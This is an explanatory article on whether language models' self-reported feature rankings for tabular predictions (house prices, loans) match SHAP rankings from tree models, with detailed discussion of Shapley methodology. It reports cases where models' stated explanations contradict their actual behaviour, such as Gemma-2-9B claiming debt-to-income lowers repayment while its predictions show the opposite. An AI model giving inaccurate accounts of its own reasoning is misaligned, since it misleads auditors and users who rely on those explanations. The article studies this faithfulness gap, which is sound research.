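# Comparing Language Model Explanations with SHAP Rankings on Tabular Predictions

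## The three rankings involved and what faithfulness means

Tabular prediction means predicting an outcome from a row of named features, such as a house's sale price from its floor area, grade and location, or a borrower's chance of repaying a loan from income, interest rate and existing debts. Statistical models built for tables do most of this work, but large language models can do it too, and they can list the features that mattered most when asked. Researchers often check that list by training a tree model on the same data, using a method named SHAP to rank the features by their effect on the tree model's predictions, and comparing the two lists. The lists describe different models, which affects how much a match between them can show.

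### Two ways to predict from a row

"Tree model" here means a gradient-boosted ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a row (floor area above 150 square metres? grade above 8?) until the row reaches a leaf, and the number stored at that leaf is the prediction. A single tree's predictions are crude, so gradient boosting trains many trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are well-known implementations. The combined model is often accurate but has too many trees for a person to follow. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used 6,765 trees in a single model of mortality risk.

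Tree models dominated prediction on tabular data for years but no longer rank first. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) puts TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 at the state of the art. Both are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on billions of table rows. The same paper includes CatBoost, a tree model, as a strong baseline that works well without tuning. Tree models are also useful for comparisons with language models because their SHAP values can be computed exactly and quickly.

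A language model takes text as input, so each table row must first be converted to text. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) tried nine formats. One is a list of column names and values. Another turns each cell into a short sentence ("The age is 42. The education is Master.") and follows the row with a question, such as whether this person earns more than 50,000 dollars. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) uses the plain form "Feature A: 1.2, Feature B: 3.4". Column names matter to a language model because they let it apply prior knowledge, which TabLLM was designed to exploit. If "annual income" were renamed "column 7", a retrained LightGBM model would make the same predictions, but a language model could no longer use what its training text had taught it about income.

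In a zero-shot prompt the model gets a description of the task and the row, with no solved cases. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, worked this way: their prompt lists 21 features of a loan application and requests the probability that the borrower will repay in full, with a brief explanation. The alternative is to put labelled examples in the prompt. Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, gave the model three or ten other properties with their prices before the one to value. The usual name for this is few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights alone. (The "few-shot" results in TabLLM are a different thing. There the labelled rows served to fine-tune the model.)

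### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in 2010, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. It spread widely after Lundberg and Lee (2017) named it SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the players are the feature values of one row, and the gain is the difference between the model's prediction for that row and its average prediction.

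Write *v*(*S*) for the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known. With *M* features in all, forming the set *N*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to the known features in *S*. The fraction in front weights this change by the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula is therefore equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, recording the change in the prediction when *i* is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orderings.

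For example, suppose a model predicts house prices from area and location, and its average prediction is 300 (in thousands). For one house, the expected prediction is 360 given only the area, 340 given only the location, and 420 given both.

| Order of revealing | Credit to area | Credit to location |
|---|---|---|
| Area, then location | 360 − 300 = 60 | 420 − 360 = 60 |
| Location, then area | 420 − 340 = 80 | 340 − 300 = 40 |
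| Average (Shapley value) | 70 | 50 |

Area receives 70 and location 50. These add up to 120, the difference between the average of 300 and the prediction of 420. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. On their own, area is worth 60 and location 40, so the remaining 20 appears only when both are known. The Shapley value splits that 20 evenly between them.

The 70 is the average effect of revealing the area of this house to the model, taken over cases in which more or fewer of the other features are already visible. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns against taking a Shapley value for the effect of removing a feature. In this example, hiding the area while leaving the location visible lowers the expected prediction from 420 to 340, a drop of 80.

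A SHAP value is a Shapley value with *v*(*S*) defined as the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known, although implementations differ in how they average over the unknown ones. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only this one satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

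The importance scores built into tree packages violate consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed this with two small trees that score a patient's risk from fever and cough. The first tree gives 80 when both symptoms are present and roughly 0 otherwise. The second gives the same scores, plus 10 whenever there is a cough. Cough therefore matters more than fever in the second tree, but two popular scores rank it lower: gain, the total error reduction from splits on a feature, and split count, the number of those splits. SHAP values rank cough higher. The paper also gives a fast, exact algorithm for computing SHAP values on trees. Without one, the formula requires a sum over every subset of features, and the 21 features of the loan data have more than two million subsets.

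All of this concerns one row at a time. To rank features for a whole dataset, researchers average the absolute values of each feature's SHAP values over many rows, which gives the mean absolute SHAP. They use absolute values because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. Suppose that for a second, smaller house, area contributes −70 and location +10. The plain average for area over the two houses is zero, which would make area look irrelevant. The mean absolute values are 70 for area and 30 for location, so area correctly ranks first.

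A feature can rank low when its effects are averaged over a dataset and still determine the prediction for a given person. In the survival data that Lundberg and colleagues analysed, age was the most important risk factor overall, while systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people with high readings.

### The rankings and what each comparison measures

The **stated ranking** is the list of important features that a language model gives when asked. After the model had estimated a price and given a price range, Geerts and colleagues asked it in the same conversation for the five features it had considered most important, chosen from the column names.

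The **tree ranking** orders features by their mean absolute SHAP value in the tree model. Geerts and colleagues computed it for LightGBM on their test houses, counting the two coordinates as one feature.

The **reliance ranking** orders features by how much they change the language model's own predictions. The researcher alters the inputs, runs the model again and records how far the prediction moves, without asking the model about itself. AlMarri and colleagues estimated SHAP values this way for three open language models on a sample of 250 loans.

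Any two of these lists can be set side by side, and each pairing answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Stated ranking against tree ranking | Agreement: does the language model name the features that drive the tree model? |
| Stated ranking against reliance ranking | Faithfulness: does the language model name the features that drive its own predictions? |
| Reliance ranking against tree ranking | Whether the same features drive both models |

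The loan study shows how much the choice of ranking can matter. Of the ten features in its table of SHAP importances, the loan's grade, a letter from A to G, ranks last for LightGBM and first for all three language models. The term of the loan, 36 or 60 months, ranks third for LightGBM but has almost no effect on two of the language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Part of the gap over grade may be an artefact, since the data also contain a finer sub-grade (A1 to G5) that makes the letter redundant, and LightGBM relies heavily on the sub-grade. Still, a language model that truthfully named grade as its most important feature would score badly against LightGBM's ranking.

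AlMarri and colleagues also collected statements from the models, but asked for directions of effect rather than a ranking. All three models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. For Gemma-2-9B, however, the SHAP values showed that high ratios raised the predicted likelihood of repayment. This discrepancy is between the model's statement and its own behaviour, and does not involve LightGBM.

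### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on evaluating explanations of language-processing models, gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper gives the example of a system with a separate component that writes a justification for each decision, trained on justifications that people wrote. These justifications will tend to read well, but nothing in the component's training ties them to how the system decided.

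They worry about readers who take a plausible explanation for a faithful one. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reports the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing and wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. A loan officer reading a tidy list of risk factors is in a similar position.

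Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply directly to feature rankings. First, a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Second, the test should not use answers that people have marked as correct, because those reflect what the model ought to do, and a faithful explanation of a bad prediction has to report the bad reasons behind it. Papers have often failed to separate faithfulness from what people find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper as an example, and that paper does offer user studies of human intuition as evidence for its method.

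Even an explanation that helps users may not be faithful. The authors imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

A ranked list of features cannot capture a model's whole reasoning process. It can rank inputs by how much they matter, and that ranking can be tested, for example by erasing the top features and seeing whether the prediction changes. Faithfulness is therefore used here in a narrower sense, to mean that an explanation matches whatever drives the predictions of the model it is about. Even a faithful ranking leaves out some information. In the house example, area was worth 60 without the location and 80 with it,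 and no single position in a ranking can express that difference. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere, since each is an approximation, and they argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of declaring a method faithful or unfaithful.

Under these definitions, a comparison with the tree ranking does not itself test faithfulness, because the tree ranking describes a different model. But it is much easier to make, since it requires one extra question to the language model and one trained tree model, whereas a reliance ranking requires running the language model many times on altered rows. Researchers therefore often measure agreement, although a house buyer or a bank's auditor would want to know about faithfulness. This raises the question of what, if anything, we can infer about faithfulness from agreement.

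## The house-price study that compared GPT-4o-mini with LightGBM

In the abstract of their house-price paper, Geerts and colleagues write that language models explain their predictions in agreement with state-of-the-art models, "confirming their trustworthiness". The paper gives enough of its prompt and error figures for a reader to check that conclusion. Location strongly influenced LightGBM's predictions, but GPT-4o-mini left it off its list of important features in three of the four housing markets.

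### The data and the prompt

The researchers wanted to find out whether a buyer with no dataset or programming skills could get a decent valuation from a language model, since sellers know more about a property and its local market than buyers do. Feature lists were the last of their four research questions, after prompt design, accuracy and price ranges, and they take up two paragraphs and a figure in the main text.

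| | King County, US | Flanders, Belgium | Barcelona, Spain | Beijing, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of price | Sale | Sale | Asking | Sale |
| Period | 2014–2015 | 2015–2023 | 2018 | 2015–2017 |
| Training rows | 12,914 | 174,135 | 25,714 | 117,349 |
| Variables | 14 | 16 | 35 | 17 |

Geerts and colleagues reported results on a random sample of 1,000 test houses from each market. They tested three language models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini and two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

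Each conversation had three steps. The researchers first asked the model for a price, using a prompt that told it that it was a real estate expert, described the house, and gave the transaction date and the lowest, highest and median prices in the training data. Because language models handle raw coordinates badly, the researchers also looked up a street address for each pair of coordinates in OpenStreetMap and included both the address and the coordinates in the prompt. They then asked for a price range with 90% coverage, meaning that nine in ten such ranges should contain the true price. Finally, they asked for the five most important features.

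The first prompt had twelve versions. It included no example houses with prices, three or ten houses near the target house, three or ten houses with similar characteristics, or five of each kind, and each option came with or without a short report on the housing market. The version with five of each kind and no report did best on average, so the researchers continued those conversations into the later steps. The conversation therefore already contained the prices of five nearby houses when GPT-4o-mini named its five features.

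LightGBM ran with its default settings, as a practitioner might use it. It was trained on the full training set, whereas each prompt gave the language model at most ten examples. LightGBM received the two coordinates as separate columns and no address. Its feature ranking counts the coordinates as one feature because the language model also received an address. Geerts and colleagues trained a second LightGBM model without coordinates, which helps in interpreting the lists.

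### How accurate the predictions were

The error figures suggest what information each model received. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, the average gap between the predicted and actual price as a share of the actual price. The language models had the ten mixed examples in their prompts, and the nearest-neighbour method interpolates the price from ten neighbours selected in the same way.

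| | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.1% | 34.4% | 18.3% | 40.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 21.1% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 38.1% |
| LightGBM without coordinates | 23.9% | 31.4% | 19.4% | 24.3% |
| LightGBM | 13.8% | 26.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |

LightGBM with coordinates was the most accurate in every market. Without coordinates, it was about as accurate as GPT-4o-mini in Flanders and Barcelona, clearly worse in King County and far better in Beijing. The best prompt also varied by market. In King County, a prompt with a market report and the ten nearest houses reduced GPT-4o-mini's error to 13.9%, practically the same as LightGBM's.

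The Barcelona results may overstate the accuracy of all the models. The listings come from an open data package that Rey-Blanco, Arbues and colleagues describe in *idealista18*. A home that stays on the market appears again in the next quarter's listings, so the package's 61,486 Barcelona listings cover only 46,729 homes. The training, validation and test rows that Geerts and colleagues report add up to 61,348, so they must have kept nearly all the repeats. Some test homes may have earlier listings in the training data, which would make their prices easier to predict.

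### Where the two lists matched and where they differed

GPT-4o-mini and LightGBM generally agreed about hedonic features, which are characteristics of the property itself, such as its size and amenities. Geerts and colleagues show the overlap between the two top-five lists in a Venn diagram for each market. In the text, they describe the match without a count, an overlap score or an estimate of the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of five from King County's 14 variables would share nearly two on average.

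The lists differed on location and time. Locational features, especially coordinates, were consistently among LightGBM's top predictors, but GPT-4o-mini prioritized them only in Barcelona. In Beijing, LightGBM also ranked the transaction date highly, while GPT-4o-mini did not. An appendix reports the same general result for Llama 3.1 70B, which matched LightGBM on hedonic features but did not pick up coordinates or transaction date. This makes the gap less likely to be specific to one model, but both language models answered the same question after the same kind of prompt, so any fault in the question would affect both.

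Barcelona may be an exception because of the columns in its dataset. Besides coordinates, the data of Rey-Blanco and colleagues include the distance to the city centre, to the metro and to the Diagonal, the city's main street. A language model can connect a column named "distance to city centre" with price much more easily than it can a longitude of 2.17. This is only a guess, because Geerts and colleagues do not list the 35 variables they used or name the locational feature that GPT-4o-mini chose.

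GPT-4o-mini answered separately for each house, which would give about 1,000 lists per market, but each diagram shows a single list. The paper also does not describe how the researchers pooled the answers, and the choice of method could change the diagrams. Suppose the model put location first for 400 houses and left it out for the rest, and put the number of bathrooms fifth for 600. Counting mentions would rank bathrooms higher, but awarding five points for a first place and one for a fifth would rank location higher, by 2,000 points to 600.

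Geerts and colleagues are also vague about how they merged the coordinates. They write that they aggregated the SHAP values, which could mean adding them with their signs or adding their absolute values. If latitude adds 30 to a predicted price and longitude subtracts 20, location gets 10 by the first method and 50 by the second.

It is also unclear what counted as naming location. GPT-4o-mini had to answer with variable names, so if latitude and longitude were listed separately, naming both would have taken two of its five places, whereas location took only one in LightGBM's ranking. A list of five also doesn't show whether the model considered a missing feature sixth most important or ignored it. Anyone repeating the comparison would first need to settle these choices using the paper's public code repository.

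### What the paper concludes about trust

The paper's claims about trust are weakest in the methods section and strongest in the abstract. In the methods section, Geerts and colleagues write that they "do not attempt to evaluate the ground truth correctness of these explanations". They say they aim to see how far two different kinds of model align, and they leave faithfulness to future work. In the results section, they write that the alignment on hedonic features suggests "a degree of trustworthiness". In the abstract, they write that it confirms trustworthiness, although they begin the same sentence by saying that self-explanations require cautious interpretation.

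The methods section describes the evidence most accurately, because the overlap measures agreement, not faithfulness. To check faithfulness, Geerts and colleagues suggest expert assessments or adversarial testing. Experts could judge whether a list makes sense for a given market, but that would assess plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines rule out as a test of faithfulness. Adversarial testing is more promising if it involves altering the inputs and observing how the predictions change.

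The study did check the price ranges that the models gave with their predictions, and they were unreliable. The ranges should have contained the true price 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's did so for 40.3% of the Barcelona homes, its best result, and for 1.2% of those in Beijing. Llama 3.1 70B did better in every market but never got above 64%. This is a reason not to take the models' feature lists on trust, but it doesn't refute them, because a model can give inaccurate price ranges and still correctly list the features it used.

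### Two readings of the missing location

Geerts and colleagues infer from the lists that language models are weak at spatial reasoning. On this reading, GPT-4o-mini did not name location because it could make little use of it, probably because coordinates split badly into tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) and addresses are hard to connect to prices.

Later work by Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, supports the point about tokens. The text coordinates of two neighbouring points can differ in several tokens, while two distant points can share many. The researchers asked three open models to describe places in Los Angeles and London from their location. Without further training, two did worse than a baseline that picked descriptions at random, and the third did only slightly better. After training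 on local descriptions, text coordinates seem to have worked more like labels for known places than like positions on a map. Models given text coordinates were good at recalling places they had seen, but in districts held out of the training data they did worse than models given a continuous numerical encoding of position.

However, GPT-4o-mini also had the address. Geerts and colleagues took the idea of adding addresses from *GeoLLM*, an earlier study that found that language models know enough geography to predict an area's population density or average income. According to *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), GeoLLM showed that a prompt with bare coordinates brings out little of this knowledge and that adding context brings out much more. Location may therefore still have affected GPT-4o-mini's prices, even if the model handled coordinates poorly.

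Alternatively, location may have shaped the predictions even though GPT-4o-mini didn't list it. The King County errors support this reading. GPT-4o-mini's error there was 18.6%, compared with 23.9% for the LightGBM model that had every column except the coordinates. Examples of nearby houses also generally helped the language models more than examples of similar houses did, except in Beijing. The drop to 13.9% came with a prompt whose examples were all nearby houses, though the market report in that prompt may explain part of the drop.

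GPT-4o-mini may not have needed the address to beat LightGBM without coordinates in King County. The nearest-neighbour method, which cannot reason, also beat that version of LightGBM, with an error of 21.1%. The researchers' code had used location to select half of the ten examples, so the prices of those houses carried information about the neighbourhood. GPT-4o-mini could have benefited from this by staying close to the example prices. It may also have gained from general knowledge of house prices, which LightGBM lacks. In Flanders, where GPT-4o-mini had the same kind of examples, it did no better than LightGBM without coordinates.

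If location affected the predictions through the example houses, the wording of the question is a problem, because the model had to choose from the names of the variables and could not answer "the prices of the nearby houses you showed me". Even a perfectly accurate report might therefore have left out the coordinates. The omission is also surprising if the model was simply repeating common wisdom about house prices, since most buyers would say that location is a primary determinant of property value. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (Hossain, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes it the same way.

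For the transaction date in Beijing, GPT-4o-mini's errors fit its list better. Its percentage errors had a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points around an average size of 41%, so it missed most prices by a similar proportion. The nearest-neighbour method showed a similar pattern. A model would make such errors if it reused prices from earlier sales without adjusting for a strong market trend. Adding a market report cut Llama 3.1 70B's error from 40.2% to 33.2%, which suggests that the prompt had lacked information about the trend. GPT-4o-mini may have left the date off its list because it made little use of it.

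Inferring weak spatial reasoning from the absence of location in GPT-4o-mini's list also assumes that the list faithfully reflects what influenced its predictions, which the study did not test. Geerts and colleagues warn that self-explanations are not always reliable. Their stronger evidence is the Beijing errors, which do not depend on the model's explanations. Coordinates cut LightGBM's error there from 24.3% to 10.6%, while GPT-4o-mini's error stayed above 41% even with nearby examples.

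To separate the two readings, a researcher would have to change only the location in the prompt. One way is to give the target house the address and coordinates of a house in a much more expensive or much cheaper area, while keeping the ten examples. The other is to keep the target's address and replace the five nearby examples with similar houses from elsewhere.

| What moves the predicted price | What it would mean |
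|---|---|
| Neither change | GPT-4o-mini made little use of location, and its list was right to omit it |
| Only the new address | GPT-4o-mini used the location of the house and failed to list it |
| Only the new examples | Location worked through the neighbours' prices, which the list could not name |
| Both changes | Location worked in both ways, and the list missed at least the first |

Almost any edit to a prompt will shift the predicted price a little, so the researcher would need to compare the effect of a new address with the effect of changing a feature that GPT-4o-mini did name, for example by swapping in another house's floor area. If a new address typically moves the price further than a new value for one of the five listed features, then location belonged on the list. The zero-shot prompt would suit the address swap better, because it contains no neighbouring houses whose prices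 could reveal the location.

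## Obtaining the two rankings

Both the tree ranking and the stated ranking depend on the researcher's choices. Retraining LightGBM with a new random seed, or asking a language model for scores instead of a list, can reorder the features without making the predictions noticeably better or worse. Papers often don't report these choices. For example, Geerts and colleagues didn't explain how they pooled GPT-4o-mini's lists.

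### Filling in hidden features

The Shapley formula uses the tree model's expected prediction when only some of a row's features are known. SHAP software estimates this by keeping the known features, filling in the rest with values from other rows, and averaging the resulting predictions. Researchers disagree about which rows those values should come from.

With independent filling, they can come from any row:

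$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

With conditional filling, they come only from rows that match this one on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x*<sub>*S*</sub> are the known values and *X*<sub>*S̄*</sub> are the hidden features. If the only known feature of a house is its floor area of 250 square metres, independent filling will sometimes give it one bathroom, while conditional filling will usually give it two or three. Researchers also call independent filling "interventional" and conditional filling "observational".

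Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and used independent filling as an easier approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the better definition. In their example, two inputs always have the same value, and the model uses only the first.

In a housing example, a table lists floor area in both square metres and square feet, but the model uses only the square metres. It predicts 400 for large houses and 200 for small ones. The two sizes are equally common, so the average prediction is 300. For a large house, independent filling credits the whole difference of 100 from the average to the square-metres column. Conditional filling credits 50 to each column because the square feet alone are enough to work out the prediction, even though changing them would never change it.

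Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling on causal grounds. They argue that explaining a model means finding out how its output responds when someone changes its inputs. A person can type a new number into one column and leave the others alone, whatever the real house is like. Independent filling describes this operation and needs no assumptions about what causes what in the housing market.

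But independent filling creates rows that could never occur, such as a 250-square-metre house with one tiny room. The model had nothing similar in its training data, so its predictions for such rows may be meaningless. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on whether the aim is to explain a particular model or to learn about the world. They reject an earlier argument by Kumar and colleagues that having two versions is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values.

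They illustrate each aim with an experiment. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan data and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. They then set the features to their average values one by one, in that order. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. This result was more or less guaranteed, because in a linear model the SHAP value from independent filling is

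$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

where *β*<sub>*i*</sub> is the feature's weight and *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> its average. That is exactly how far the output moves when the feature goes to its average.

In the second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 true genes because it assigned importance to genes that the Lasso had dropped but that were correlated with ones it kept. Independent filling did better when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. The ranking therefore depended on the type of model as well as the type of SHAP value.

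*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between independent and conditional filling as controversial. Independent filling is the better default for a tree ranking because the ranking is meant to describe the tree model. A second ranking with conditional filling is useful if the language model was asked about house prices in general, because its answer may then be about the market.

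Many researchers may be using neither method. The SHAP package applies independent filling to tree models only if the user supplies background rows. Otherwise it defaults to a path-dependent method, which *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced as an estimate of conditional filling. The algorithm follows the branch the row would take at each split on a known feature, but when the feature is hidden, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each.

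This can give different credit to features that play identical roles. Suppose that of 100 houses, 10 are large and central, 40 large and outlying, 40 small and central, and 10 small and outlying. A tree predicts 500 for large central houses, 200 for small outlying ones and 300 for the rest, so the average is 310. Size and location are interchangeable, so for a large central house they should get equal credit for the 190 by which its prediction exceeds the average.

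| Method | Credit to size | Credit to location |
|---|---|---|
| Independent filling | 95 | 95 |
| Conditional filling | 95 | 95 |
| Path-dependent, size at the first split | 65 | 125 |
| Path-dependent, location at the first split | 125 | 65 |

In the third row, when the size is known and the location is hidden, the algorithm has already reached the branch for large houses, where only 10 of 50 are central. It calculates an expected value of 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 300 = 340, as conditional filling would. When the location is known and the size is hidden, the algorithm divides the houses evenly at the first split and calculates 400, as independent filling would. A boosted model contains many trees that split in different orders, which may partly reduce this difference, but supplying background rows is still safer.

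### Background rows, output scale and the rows averaged

The background rows also determine the average prediction that SHAP values are measured against. If the predicted prices of waterfront houses are explained using a background of other waterfront houses, being on the waterfront gets no credit, because all the houses share that feature. If the background is drawn from the whole county, being on the waterfront may get more credit than any other feature. The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random rows, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

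That is practical for a tree model but not always for a language model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), a second study of financial predictions from the same group as the loan paper, estimated SHAP values for language models with only five background rows, each the centre of a cluster. Even so, the loan data required about 440 model calls per row, or 110,000 for the 250 rows explained. If a tree ranking is compared with a reliance ranking from such a small background, the tree's SHAP values should use the same five rows.

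For yes-or-no outcomes, the researcher must also choose the output scale. XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers produce log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", and SHAP explains these by default. Suppose one feature raises a borrower's log-odds of repaying from 4 to 6, and another raises a different borrower's from −0.5 to 0.5. The first effect is twice as large in log-odds, but it raises the probability of repaying only from 98.2% to 99.8%, while the second raises it from 38% to 62%. A feature that mostly separates safe borrowers from very safe ones will therefore rank higher on the log-odds scale than on the probability scale.

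Language models usually give a probability when asked for a prediction, so probability is the natural scale for the comparison. SHAP values can be computed on that scale only with independent filling. A similar problem arises with house prices if the tree model predicts the logarithm of the price. Its SHAP values then measure proportional effects, which give expensive houses less weight than values in dollars would.

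The mean absolute SHAP depends on which rows go into the mean. For example, the guide to SHAP's *bar plot* shows separate rankings for men and women from one model of census incomes. The tree ranking should use the same rows that the language model explained. If there are only a few hundred, features with similar means may swap places in another sample. Recomputing the ranking on random resamples of the rows shows which positions are stable.

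### Correlated features and equally accurate models

The table with two floor-area columns also shows how a ranking can change while the predictions stay the same. Suppose three models all predict 400 for large houses and 200 for small ones, but use different columns for the area. Independent filling gives these SHAP values for a large house:

| Columns the model uses | Credit to square metres | Credit to square feet |
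|---|---|---|
| Square metres only | 100 | 0 |
| Square feet only | 0 | 100 |
| Average of the two | 50 | 50 |

If location is worth 70 for the same house, an area column ranks first in the first two models and location ranks first in the third. Conditional filling gives 50 to each area column in all three models, because it depends only on predictions for rows that can occur, and the models make the same predictions for those rows.

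Weaker correlations have a smaller effect of the same kind. Chen and colleagues simulated a model that adds up three standardised inputs with weights of 1, 2 and 3. For a row where every input equals 1, the credits are 1, 2 and 3 if the inputs are independent. If the second and third inputs have a correlation of *ρ*, conditional filling gives them credits of 2 + *ρ*/2 and 3 − *ρ*/2. At a correlation of 0.8, these credits are 2.4 and 2.6.

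Conditional filling can even give credit to a column the model never received. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, conditional filling gave it some credit and lowered the shares of the other features. This could help an auditor check whether a model is using permitted features as stand-ins for a forbidden one. But in a comparison with a language model's stated ranking, it would reward the language model for naming a feature the tree model ignores.

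Real tables contain many near-duplicate features, such as grade and sub-grade in the loan data. Small differences in the training sample or the random seed can decide which one a tree model splits on. The SHAP package can look for such pairs by training small XGBoost models on the features and measuring how well one can replace another. In the census data, only relationship and marital status were more than 50% redundant.

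Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2019) that many different models may predict almost as well as the best one, and some may rely heavily on a feature that others barely use. They call these models the Rashomon set and propose reporting the least and the most that any model in the set relies on a feature, rather than a single importance score. They measure reliance by how much a model's error grows when the feature's values are scrambled.

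The tree ranking is therefore one of many that the same data could support. A researcher can roughly estimate the variation by training perhaps 50 tree models with different seeds, training samples and settings, keeping those with nearly the best error on held-out rows, and computing a tree ranking for each. If location ranks first or second in all of them, a language model that leaves it out clearly disagrees with the tree models. If grade ranks anywhere from second to tenth, its position in a stated ranking is weak evidence of agreement or disagreement. This procedure will usually understate the range, because 50 models trained by the same method are only a small part of the set of models with nearly the best error, and none was trained to avoid a particular feature.

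### Objections to Shapley values as measures of importance

Some critics object to Shapley values even when the model and the filling method are settled. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva compare them with a logical definition of relevance, which counts a feature as relevant only if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision regardless of the other features' values. They construct small classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value, and others in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

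A simple lending rule shows the basic problem. A bank approves everyone with a high income, and approves people with a low income only if they have no debt. The four combinations of income and debt are equally common, so the bank approves 75% of applicants. For an applicant with a high income and some debt, income alone guarantees approval, so debt is irrelevant under the logical definition. But the bank approves only 50% of all applicants with debt. Revealing debt first therefore lowers the approval rate by 25 points, while revealing it after income doesn't change the rate. Averaging the two gives debt a Shapley value of −12.5 points, and the same calculation gives income +37.5.

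One reply is that the two measures capture different things. The logical definition identifies what was enough to settle this decision, while the Shapley value averages over situations in which the income is still unknown, where debt does lower the chance of approval. Debt also deserves some credit in a ranking for the whole dataset, because it decides the outcome for everyone with a low income. The objection is stronger against lists for single rows, since a feature could appear in the top five for an applicant whose result it could not have changed on its own.

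In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues make a broader argument about methods, including SHAP, whose credits add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline and combine linearly when models are added together. They prove that if the models can be sufficiently complex, these credits may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond to a small change in a feature.

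The linear formula above helps show why. If a house has exactly the average floor area, then *x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> is zero and area gets no credit, even if every extra square metre raises the price steeply. Averaging absolute values over many houses solves this case, because most houses aren't average, but the general problem remains because a more complex model can behave differently near a given row than further away. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly which behaviour one wants to understand and testing it by running the model on suitably altered inputs. A tree ranking is still a reasonable summary of which columns account for the spread of the model's predictions, but it is not a forecast of what would happen if one feature changed.

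### Choosing the question for the language model

A language model can answer a question about one prediction or about the task as a whole. Geerts and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about the individual house it had just valued. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, asked general questions, such as how important blood pressure is for predicting heart failure, without showing the model any rows. The resulting rankings were based on feature names alone, so they don't explain any particular prediction.

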